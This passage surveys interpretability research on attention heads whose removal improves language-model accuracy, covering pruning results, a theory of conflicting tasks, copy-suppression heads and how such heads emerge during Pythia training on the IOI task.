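*Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) removed single attention heads from four layers of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tested the pruned models on 500 mathematics problems. Some removals improved the results. The study used differently pruned copies of a model to produce a wider range of candidate answers.

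### A search for up to three heads

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether such heads exist across a broader range of tasks, without assuming any particular source of interference. For each model and task, they zeroed each head separately and scored the model on a discovery set of 374 to 2,000 examples. They kept the ten heads whose removal gave the best scores and tried removing all 175 combinations of one to three of them. They then measured the effect of removing the best combination on examples not used in the search.

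This takes much less computation than an exhaustive search, because SmolLM3's 576 heads form almost 32 million possible sets of three. The shortcut will miss heads whose removal helps only in combination, so a failed search wouldn't show that no beneficial set exists, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

The tasks were arithmetic, writing short programs (MBPP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). The table gives the results on the held-out examples. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies and test set sizes.

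| Model | Task | Intact accuracy | After removal | Gain in points | Extra correct answers | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.40% | 83.50% | 13.10 | 131 of 1,000 | 7.0 |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 82.57% | 84.92% | 2.35 | 77 of 3,270 | 2.6 |
| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 75.75% | 77.05% | 1.29 | 130 of 10,042 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 50.40% | 52.00% | 1.60 | 8 of 500 | 0.5 |
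| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | 89.50% | 90.90% | 1.40 | 14 of 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BoolQ | 80.21% | 82.35% | 2.14 | 70 of 3,270 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HellaSwag | 75.02% | 76.66% | 1.63 | 164 of 10,042 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MBPP | 60.40% | 62.20% | 1.80 | 9 of 500 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arithmetic | 68.00% | 74.30% | 6.30 | 63 of 1,000 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | BoolQ | 78.72% | 81.25% | 2.54 | 83 of 3,270 | 2.6 |
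| Llama 3.2 3B | HellaSwag | 71.64% | 73.78% | 2.14 | 215 of 10,042 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MBPP | 47.80% | 53.00% | 5.20 | 26 of 500 | 1.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues report no significance tests. The intact and ablated models answered the same questions, but the table's standard errors are calculated as if they had answered different ones. Removing at most three heads probably leaves most answers unchanged, so the last column probably understates the evidence. Even so, eight of the twelve gains exceed two standard errors. All twelve are positive, which would happen about once in 4,000 times if each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative.

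The gains on MBPP are the least certain. SmolLM3 solved eight more programming problems after the removal, but that net gain doesn't show how many it gained and lost. The difference could easily be luck if it solved 28 new problems and failed 20 that it had solved before, but is unlikely to be luck if it solved nine new ones and failed only one.

Removing the chosen heads improves held-out results, but Nguyen and colleagues also don't compare these heads with random ones. Some of the gain might therefore come from removing almost any heads, as in the Chinese tagging task. They don't list the heads they removed, so readers can't check whether any suppress copied tokens. They also say they haven't established whether a different discovery sample would lead to the same heads.

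SmolLM3 gained by far the most on arithmetic, but it ran in a mode where it doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, and after the removal it still did worse than the intact Qwen model.

### Two tasks that disagree about one feature

In the small attention model that Nguyen and colleagues built to explain such gains, two equally frequent tasks disagree about the input U. The full set-up has three numbers, U, V and W, each of which is +1 or −1 at random:

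Task A: the input is (U, V, 0) and the correct output is bV

Task B: the input is (U, 0, W) and the correct output is aU + cW

The model can't treat U differently on the two tasks, because its output is a weighted sum of the three inputs and the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the same on both. Its average squared errors are

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

Training can fit V and W perfectly by setting w₁ = b and w₂ = c. The only conflict is over w₀, the weight on U. The table shows the errors for a = 2.

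| Weight on U | Error on task A | Error on task B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Training settles on a weight of 1, half the ideal weight for task B, because this gives the lowest total error. If a single head carries only U, removing that head changes the weight from 1 to 0, which helps task A but doubles the total error.

Whether removing a head helps task A depends on how the heads divide the weights. The errors depend only on the total weight for each input, so three heads that each carried a third of every weight would produce the same errors. Removing one of them would cut the weight on U by a third, but it would also cut the weight on V, which task A needs, by a third. With b = 3, task A's error would rise from 1 to about 1.44, so no head would look harmful.

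### Why one head ends up with the feature

The first of two theorems shows that training doesn't divide the weights evenly. In the model, each head's contribution to the weight on an input is

o · v · tanh(q · k)

The four parameters q, k, v and o come from the head's query, key, value and output matrices. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the contribution is roughly the product of all four. Gradient descent changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, so a head that starts slightly ahead grows faster.

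Suppose that a head's four parameters all have the same value u, so that u grows at a rate of u³ while the error is large. A head that starts at 0.02 begins to grow rapidly after about 1,250 units of time, and one that starts at 0.01 does so after about 5,000. By the time the faster head grows rapidly, the slower one has only gone from 0.01 to about 0.0115. The faster head then fits the feature, which removes the error that was making the slower head grow.

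The theorem states that if the learning rate and the scale α of the starting values are small enough, training from almost any random starting point reaches the best compromise, and a single head wins each feature. The losing heads' contributions never exceed a constant times α⁴. Each of the three heads is equally likely to win a given feature, independently of which heads win the others.

The second theorem covers the case where the head that wins U wins neither V nor W, which has probability (2/3)², or 4/9. Removing that head then lowers task A's error by about a²/4 and raises task B's by about 3a²/4. If the head wins both U and W but not V, removing it also lowers task A's error, since task A doesn't use W, but raises task B's even more. Including this case, the probability that removing U's head eliminates task A's error is 2/3.

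The proofs assume one attention layer with three heads, a fixed encoding of the inputs, and diagonal matrices that keep the features from mixing. Training uses the exact average error over noiseless data, so overfitting can't explain the result. The model has no MLP layers and predicts a number, whereas a language model predicts a distribution over tokens.

The conflict also depends on the model being unable to tell the tasks apart. In the example, the third number is zero only on task A, so a more flexible model could avoid the conflict by using U only when that number isn't zero. A real transformer can often adjust what a head does to suit the context, so the theorems apply most naturally where it has failed to learn this. Nguyen and colleagues say that their theory offers one possible mechanism but doesn't identify the cause of the gains in the language models they tested.

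### From gains to collapse

Removing more heads doesn't keep improving the result. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the StarCoder2 code models, which have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The models had to fill in missing pieces of Java programs, such as a variable name or the end of a line.

Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the heads' attention patterns whether the model's answer would be correct. They then ranked the heads by how much their patterns influenced the classifier and zeroed between 1 and 800 of them. In each condition, they tested 1,000 predictions that the intact model got right and 1,000 that it got wrong.

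Zeroing a small number of top-ranked heads corrected more predictions than it spoiled. The best net gain was 271 correct predictions, for line endings in the largest model. For string literals, the best net gain was 112, in the smallest model. Removing too many heads made every previously correct prediction wrong. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, this happened after 100 to 400 were removed, depending on the task and on which end of the ranking they came from. Accuracy declined more gradually when Katzy and colleagues removed random heads.

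The classifier's ranking doesn't directly identify harmful heads. Removing a few heads whose patterns pointed to a wrong answer improved accuracy, but so did removing a few whose patterns pointed to a right one. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so removing a few heads settles the competition and removing many destroys the last working circuit.

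The net gain of 271 out of 2,000 is the source of the study's headline figure of 13.6%, and it applies to a sample that is half right and half wrong. If the intact model's accuracy is p, and removal corrects a share f of its errors but spoils a share s of its correct answers, the change in accuracy is

(1 − p) · f − p · s

Correcting 300 errors and spoiling 29 correct answers gives a net gain of 271 in the balanced sample, and so does correcting 400 and spoiling 129. In a model that is right 80% of the time, the first would raise accuracy by 3.7 points and the second would lower it by 2.3. We therefore can't tell from the net count alone whether removing the heads would help in ordinary use.

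### Removing heads to reduce overconfidence

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, tried to remove heads that cause overconfident errors, which they defined as wrong answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.5. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They used causal head gating to look for heads that support the model's confident errors and heads that don't support its confident correct answers. They combined the two groups, typically kept the six to eight heads with the highest scores, and zeroed them on every test question.

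The main comparison is with other methods for correcting a model's confidence. One of these, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by the same number, which doesn't change the top-ranked answer, so its accuracy is the same as the intact model's. Relative to that baseline, zeroing the chosen heads raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 56.1% to 58.7% on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 1.3 points on the science questions of OpenBookQA and by 0.5 points on another medical test.

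The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank more consistently. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the gap in Llama was 4.9 percentage points after the removal and 5.7 with temperature scaling. Accuracy on that test was 61.2% after the removal and 60.1% for the intact model, a difference within the uncertainty of ±6.3 points.

Other choices of heads did much more damage. The table shows Llama's accuracy on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

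| Heads zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The chosen few | 61.2% |
| Heads labelled as interfering with confident correct answers | 42.7% |
| Heads that don't support confident correct answers | 23.9% |
| Heads that support confident errors | 20.4% |
| Random heads | 21.1% |

Zeroing all the heads that support confident errors leaves the model unable to answer at all. Many of these heads presumably also support correct answers, for instance by making the model output one of the four options. Removing a head that contributes to a wrong answer therefore does not necessarily improve the model.

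Ren and colleagues use "interfering" for heads whose gates stay open when pushed towards 1 and close when pushed towards 0. Nam and colleagues call such heads irrelevant, so the loss from zeroing them is not evidence against causal head gating. Each head may be dispensable while the others remain, but removing all of them at once can still do harm.

The random control is also hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues describe the random set as matched in size, but zeroing only six to eight random heads out of 1,024 probably wouldn't reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing up to five heads chosen for a test of hazardous knowledge lowered the score on general tasks by at most 1.1 points. The random set may have matched one of the larger groups in the table, in which case the control doesn't show that removing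 the few chosen heads is better than removing a few random ones.

### The cost on other tasks

Removing a head that is harmful in one setting should do damage in any setting where the head is useful. Held and Yang found a likely case in the fifth head of layer six in XLM-R, which had a positive Shapley value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In one Swahili example, the head connected the endings of two verb forms that both mean "I live".

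When Held and Yang removed the heads that were harmful for English and used the same pruned model for all languages, XNLI accuracy in Swahili fell only from 63.4% to 63.3%. Most other languages gained about as much as they had when Held and Yang chose heads for each language separately. The researchers suggest that the head captures a pattern that is rare in Swahili and adds noise in other languages.

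Other removals have done more harm. Ablating the head in OLMo-2-7B that made the model follow misleading cues also lowered accuracy on prompts without those cues. But these prompts are similar to the ones that improved, so the drop is little evidence of how the removal affects unrelated abilities.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports how removing heads changes scores on both the target task and general tasks. On a task involving swearing, removing one head cut the score from 100 to 18.2, while the general score fell by 0.2 points. The study looked for heads that a task needs, but removing one head raised accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 53.2% to 54.7%, with no change in the general score. Removing a second head lowered accuracy to 49.8%.

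Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether removing any of their twelve sets of heads harms performance on other tasks. Their search counts the questions that the model newly gets wrong after a removal, but only within the same task and only to break ties. This leaves the main prediction of their theory untested in language models. If conflict between tasks explains the gains, removing the heads that lower SmolLM3's arithmetic score should make the model worse at something else. If it doesn't, the conflict between tasks in their small model would be a poor explanation of these gains.

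### Does higher accuracy mean a more probable target?

Removing a component can make a model's answer correct while lowering the probability of the correct token. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.30 and a rival has 0.35. If removing a head changes these to 0.20 and 0.15, the answer is now correct under a scoring method that compares only these two tokens. The lost probability has moved to tokens outside the comparison.

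If removing a component makes the target the top prediction with a probability above one half, the target's probability must have risen, because a token that isn't the top prediction can have a probability of at most one half. The same holds if the scorer rescales the probabilities of two possible answers to add up to one, but then the gain is only relative to the other answer.

Removing heads can lower the target's average log-probability over all prompts, even if it makes the target more probable on every prompt whose answer it corrects. Suppose there are two possible answers, and removal raises the target's probability from 0.48 to 0.52 on 10 prompts but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80 on another 90. Accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the target's average log-probability falls by about 0.10, so by that measure the removed heads were helping.

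Benchmark scores for longer answers are even less closely tied to the probability of a correct token. A program in MBPP has many tokens, and many different programs can be correct, so there is no single target token to track. In translation, BLEU can rise because the model chose a different phrase that happens to match the reference. The Java experiments come closest to the definition of a negative component because they measure whether the next token is correct, but they count changes in the top prediction rather than in the correct token's probability.

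Accuracy has one advantage over the target's probability, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can change that probability but not which token ranks first. If the answer is a single token, a gain in accuracy therefore means that some token gained or lost relative to another. It can't come only from a change in the model's overall confidence, which the final normalisation can cause.

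It is unclear which token's probability changed, or why. The removed heads might have suppressed the right answer, promoted a wrong one, or misdirected a later head. They might also have been biased toward one kind of answer. If most of the correct answers in a test are "yes", removing a head that always pushes the model toward "no" will raise accuracy without making the model better at understanding the questions. Measuring the gain separately on BoolQ questions with "yes" answers and those with "no" answers would help check for this.

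## Why does training keep components that lower correct answers?

Training changes a model's weights to lower its average loss over a large amount of text. A head can lower the correct token's probability in most cases and still reduce the average loss, because a confident wrong prediction adds much more to the loss than a slightly less confident correct one.

Suppose earlier layers predict that a word from the text will appear again next, and give it a probability of 0.9. On texts of this kind, they are right 70% of the time. In the other 30%, one particular alternative follows, which has the remaining probability of 0.1. The average loss is

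−0.7 × log 0.9 − 0.3 × log 0.1 = 0.76

Now add a later head that lowers the copied word's logit by 1.35. The word's probability falls to 0.7, the alternative's rises to 0.3, and the average loss becomes

−0.7 × log 0.7 − 0.3 × log 0.3 = 0.61

If removing a head raised the correct token's probability from 0.7 to 0.9 in 70% of cases and lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 in the rest, the model would do worse on average. The correct token's log-probability would rise by 0.25 in the more common case but fall by 1.10 in the other.

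Training would produce a head that lowers the copied word's logit when the model is otherwise overconfident in that word. Suppose the model gives the copied word a probability p of 0.9, but the word comes next in only 70% of the texts. The derivative of the loss with respect to the word's logit is p − 1 = −0.1 when the word comes next and p = 0.9 when it doesn't, so each mistake pushes the logit down nine times as hard as each correct prediction pushes it up. Averaged over all the texts, the derivative is p − 0.7, so gradient descent lowers the logit until p reaches 0.7.

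Training may keep attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small because it lowers the average loss, even though it makes nearly half of all predictions on web text worse.

Training could also have reached 0.7 by weakening the heads that copy, so the example doesn't explain why the model needs a separate head. One possible reason is that the same copying heads also work on texts where copying is right 95% of the time, and weakening them would make predictions worse there. A later head can also respond to the combined prediction of several copying heads, which may be too confident even if each head's contribution is reasonable alone. Alternatively, the model may not distinguish between two kinds of text and may use a compromise for both, as in the small model that Nguyen and colleagues built.

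McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why copy-suppressing heads form. They offer three theories, which differ in what the heads are supposed to correct.

### Hedging against confident mistakes

Wang and colleagues speculated that the two heads that oppose "Mary" help GPT-2 small to "hedge", which would limit its loss when it is wrong. Raising a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.10 if the token is correct, but raises it by 2.30 if the token is wrong and one alternative has all the remaining probability. The increase therefore lowers the average loss only if the token is correct more than 96% of the time.

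The main evidence is that L10H7 spreads out the model's predictions more than any other head does. McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match outcomes. In a calibrated model, for example, tokens given a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues scored GPT-2 small's overconfidence from 0, for perfect calibration, to 1, for a model that is always completely certain. They then removed each head's direct effect and scored the model again. Removing L10H7's effect changed the score markedly, and removing that of L11H10 or L8H10 also changed it noticeably.

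The paper describes the L10H7 result in two conflicting ways. According to the text, removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. According to the accompanying figure's caption, L10H7 decreases overconfidence and most other heads increase it, which implies that removing L10H7 should make the model more overconfident. The caption fits the finding that predictions are more concentrated without the head, so the text probably has the direction reversed.

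Calibration is weak evidence about why the head formed. Training on log-probability penalizes overconfidence, so if most heads raise the model's confidence, some other component has to lower it. Removing that component will disturb calibration no matter why it formed. McDougall and colleagues accept that the effect on confidence may be incidental.

L10H7 acts on predicted tokens that are already in the text, which suggests that it corrects a problem with copying in particular. Hedging doesn't explain this selectivity either. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied reduce confidence in the model's top prediction whether or not the token has appeared before.

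### Correcting naive copying

Most words are more likely to appear in a text if they have already appeared in it. According to the second theory, early heads learn to use this pattern but copy words too readily, and suppressing heads then form to correct them. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that GPT-2 small completes "All's fair in love and" with another "love" when head L10H7 is ablated.

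This theory explains why L10H7 detects copies and why it doesn't need to distinguish correct copies from incorrect ones. If copying is too strong on average, a head that weakens it is useful even if it sometimes weakens correct copies. This fits the evidence from Campregher and colleagues that amplifying such heads can also stop a model from repeating a true statement.

L10H7 barely suppresses function words, but this does not distinguish between the theories. If the head corrects naive copying, the exception makes sense because there should be little naive copying of function words. McDougall and colleagues point out that the other theories predict the same exception. Function words have shorter unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small, which may make the model less confident about them and leave less need for hedging. Shorter vectors also reduce the self-copying described by the third theory.

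A better test is to check when the heads appear during training. If suppression corrects copying, it should develop alongside copying or soon afterwards. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy-suppressing heads emerge over roughly the same period in the Pythia models. That agrees with the theory, but doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Offsetting shared embeddings

The third theory concerns models like GPT-2, which use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Suppose token u has the vector w_u. If nothing else changed the residual stream, the logit of each possible next token v would be, apart from normalisation,

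w_v · w_u

For the current token, this score is the squared length of w_u. If all the vectors had the same length, no other token could score higher. The model therefore starts with a bias towards immediately repeating the current word, as in "love love", which is rarely correct. Later components have to counteract this bias, and suppressing heads might be among them.

The formula also gives the same value if you swap u and v. A model with no layers and shared embeddings therefore can't raise the score for "York" after "New" without raising the score for "New" after "York" by the same amount. This is one way to explain Elhage and colleagues' result that such a model can't perfectly capture which word follows which.

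Shared embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. It was weaker there than in GPT-2, so sharing the matrices may strengthen it.

The theory also fits poorly with what L10H7 does in the trained model. At the end of "All's fair in love and", the current token is "and", so the shared matrix makes another "and" more likely, but L10H7 suppresses "love" instead. The theory could still explain how the head began. McDougall and colleagues suggest checking whether such heads attend mostly to the current token early in training, as they would if they first learned to stop immediate repetition.

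### A head's origin and its later role

A head's role in the finished model may differ from the reason it formed. For example, McDougall and colleagues note that L10H7 could have formed for some other reason and later come to suppress closely related words.

Heads' roles can change a great deal during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified the induction heads in three models of about a billion parameters at successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The induction heads present when induction first formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. By this measure, two sets of six heads that share three overlap by one third.

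Some of the strongest early heads later lost the behaviour. In OLMoE, the leading head's selectivity score fell from 165 at formation to 3 at the end of training, and the second head's fell from 156 to 1. One therefore can't infer how a behaviour arose by looking only at the heads responsible for it at the end. These heads promote copying, so the results don't show that suppressing heads change as much.

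### Early in training, Pythia prefers the wrong name

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin tested Pythia models on IOI throughout training, measuring how often the correct name, "Mary", had a higher logit than the repeated name, "John". Choosing at random would give an accuracy of 0.5. In Pythia-160M, accuracy fell to 0.317 at step 2,000 of 143,000, after about 4 billion training tokens. It fell to 0.293 in Pythia-410M and 0.363 in Pythia-1B, then rose almost to 1 in all three models.

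Pythia-160M was improving overall during its dip on IOI. On a fixed sample of text from the Pile, its loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

Dahiya and Blondin also found the dip in nine other versions of Pythia-160M, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. These versions' lowest accuracies averaged 27.7%. On 34 hand-written prompts with more varied wording, the original Pythia-160M preferred the correct name only 2.9% of the time at the same checkpoint.

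Even at its lowest point, Pythia-160M wasn't confidently answering "John". It gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on 98.7% of prompts its top prediction was neither name. This may be one reason the overall loss could keep falling. Another may be that such sentences are probably rare in ordinary text.

Dahiya and Blondin next disrupted the information the model had stored at the second "John" by replacing the residual stream there, across several layers, with random vectors of the same length. At step 2,000 this raised the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 0.92, from −0.75 to +0.17, so the stored information had been harming the prediction. The finished model depended on that information, and the same intervention lowered the difference by 4.13.

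### Heads that copy the repeated name

To find out which heads caused the early preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each head separately on a set of selection prompts. They kept a head only if the replacement raised both the probability of "Mary" and what they call the three-name margin:

logit of correct name − max(logit of repeated name, logit of a third name)

The third name doesn't appear in the prompt, so a large margin means the correct name scores higher than names in general, not just "John". The heads that passed were therefore negative components on these prompts. Dahiya and Blondin ranked these heads on further prompts and fixed the set before measuring the main results.

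The main test required a replacement for each head's output that didn't insert a new name. A replacement taken from a single prompt about Alice might help "Mary" only by promoting "Alice" at the expense of "John". The replacement, called the control mean, was therefore the head's average output at the final position over many prompts in which no name repeats, with the names in both orders. The test prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the prompts used for the average.

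When the researchers replaced all the selected heads with their control means, the logit difference improved at all four checkpoints, each taken when that model's accuracy was lowest. One model is a version of Pythia-160M that the researchers trained themselves so they could save checkpoints more often. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Heads replaced | Change in logit difference | Change in three-name margin |
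|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, retrained | 12 | +0.180 [0.004, 0.362] | +0.115 [−0.072, 0.292] |
| Pythia-160M | 21 | +0.804 [0.529, 1.132] | +0.501 [0.209, 0.846] |
| Pythia-410M | 17 | +0.285 [0.179, 0.388] | +0.226 [0.103, 0.345] |
| Pythia-1B | 22 | +0.381 [0.165, 0.640] | +0.139 [−0.064, 0.404] |

The heads clearly favoured "John" over "Mary" in the three official models, but the result for the retrained model is borderline. Two of the four intervals for the three-name margin include zero, so in those models the correct name may not have risen relative to names in general. The intervals allow for differences between sentence templates, but each is based on only three or four groups of templates. The main test gives only logit differences, so it doesn't directly show that the probability of "Mary" rose on the new prompts.

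The selected heads seem to account for only part of the early error in the larger models. On the main test prompts, "Mary" trailed "John" by 0.70 in Pythia-410M and 0.54 in Pythia-1B, while replacing the heads produced gains of 0.29 and 0.38.

Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the heads were copying the name. They left the prompt unchanged but replaced the value vectors that the selected heads read at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had a different name there. A head that supported "John" for some other reason would not be expected to support the new name instead. In Pythia-160M, the logit of "John" fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The other three models showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. This is strong evidence that the heads promote a competing name by copying it.

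The repetition itself doesn't seem to give "John" a special boost. To check, the researchers measured a name's logit when it appeared in both of the positions that "John" occupies, in either one alone, or in neither:

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither

A positive value would mean that two mentions of the same name reinforce each other. All four models gave negative values, from −0.34 to −1.25, so two mentions raised the logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. A simple tendency to copy names could therefore explain why the models favor "John", which appears twice, over "Mary", which appears once.

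### The suppressing head develops later

The finished Pythia models contain heads that help on IOI by lowering the logit of "John", the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin traced one of them, L8H9 in Pythia-160M, back through training. At step 2,000, when accuracy was lowest, it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention and lowered that name's logit by only 0.03. By step 3,000 these figures had risen to 85% and 1.34, and by the end of training to 93% and 6.22. The corresponding heads in the two larger models were also nearly inactive at first.

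They then copied the head's fully trained weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged, so the head's inputs still came from the early model's other components. For comparison, they transplanted eight random heads in the same way. The table shows how much each transplant closed the gap between the early and final logit differences.

| Model | Early logit difference | After transplanting the suppressing head | End of training | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight random heads |
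|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

One head was therefore enough to make each early model prefer the correct name on average. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy in Pythia-160M only from 0.317 to 0.363, so training had to change where the head attended and what it wrote, not just how strongly it wrote.

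In Pythia-410M, adding eight heads that promote the correct name raised recovery from 67.9% to 88.1%. The final performance depends on both promoting "Mary" and suppressing "John".

By the end of training, replacing the heads that had promoted "John" had a much smaller effect and no longer consistently helped. In at least one model, the official Pythia-160M, these once-negative components remained and, as a set, eventually became useful for the task.

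The order of events supports the theory that suppression develops to correct naive copying. In the retrained model, which has the most frequent checkpoints, the copying heads were reliably harmful by step 1,800, while a larger group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. But the suppressing heads in this group may not respond to the model's prediction as L10H7 does, so they are only indirect evidence about how L10H7 formed.

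### GPT-2, OLMo and other tasks

Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in the two GPT-2 models from the Stanford project. At step 1,500, both models preferred the wrong name. When they replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output on a matched prompt without a repeated name, the logit difference improved by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the head that would later suppress "John" changed almost nothing. In the finished models, replacing the MLP output lowered the logit difference by more than 4, and replacing the head lowered it by 1.5 to 1.9.

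The evidence from OLMo-1B, from a third model family, is less detailed because the experiment didn't identify any copying or suppressing heads. Early in training, the model's accuracy was 0.437, just below chance. Replacing the residual stream at the second "John" with its value from a prompt without the repetition raised the logit difference by 0.04 early on and lowered it by 5.14 at the end of training. The effect of information about the repetition therefore reversed here too.

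The early preference for the wrong name also appears in the largest Pythia models. Accuracy fell to 0.323 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and to 0.420 in the one with 12 billion. The researchers didn't trace individual heads in these models either.

Other tasks gave mixed results. On a factual recall task with a competing answer, accuracy fell from 0.567 to 0.083 during training, then rose to 0.917. A head that suppressed the competing answer in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. On a task of completing a range of years, information about the starting year changed from harmful to helpful in all three Pythia models, although Pythia-410M was not below chance at the early checkpoint tested. In a subject-verb agreement task, information from a distracting noun showed no such reversal.

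In Dahiya and Blondin's full explanation, early copying gives way to later suppression. They limit this explanation to IOI in the three main Pythia models. The official checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the exact timing is uncertain. They don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may be useless until there is something to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data.

### Can the training data produce the dip?

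To test the role of the data, Dahiya and Blondin trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the examples the symbols were all different, and the correct answer was to repeat the last one. In the rest, the third symbol matched the first, and the correct answer was the middle one:

Common rule: x, y, z → z

Exception: a, b, a → b

A model that learns only the common rule gets the exceptions wrong, but its average loss still falls. Suppose there are 50 symbols, 95% of the examples follow the common rule, and the model initially gives every symbol the same probability. Its loss is then log 50, or 3.91, on every example. If it learns to give the symbol predicted by the rule a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly, its loss on exceptions rises to 6.89, but its average loss falls to 0.39.

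In all ten training runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance during training. In nine of them, replacing the repeated symbol at first helped the model choose the right answer but later hurt its accuracy. A common copying rule with rarer exceptions is therefore enough to produce both effects. The researchers didn't study which heads were responsible, so the experiment doesn't show that a suppressing head has to form.

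Eight-layer models were also trained on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of IOI-like text, then tested on new names. When IOI-like text made up 5% or 15% of the data, accuracy dipped below chance and then rose to about 0.90 in the main runs. At 30%, accuracy didn't dip but ended at only 0.757, even though the models did perfectly on names from training. Models trained without IOI-like text never learned the task.

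Two further models, trained only on ordinary web text, favoured the repeated name for long stretches of training. Replacing the information at that name's second mention improved the logit difference at 110 of the 111 checkpoints tested. Neither model later developed a strong preference for the correct name, so these runs reproduced Pythia's harmful early stage but not its recovery.
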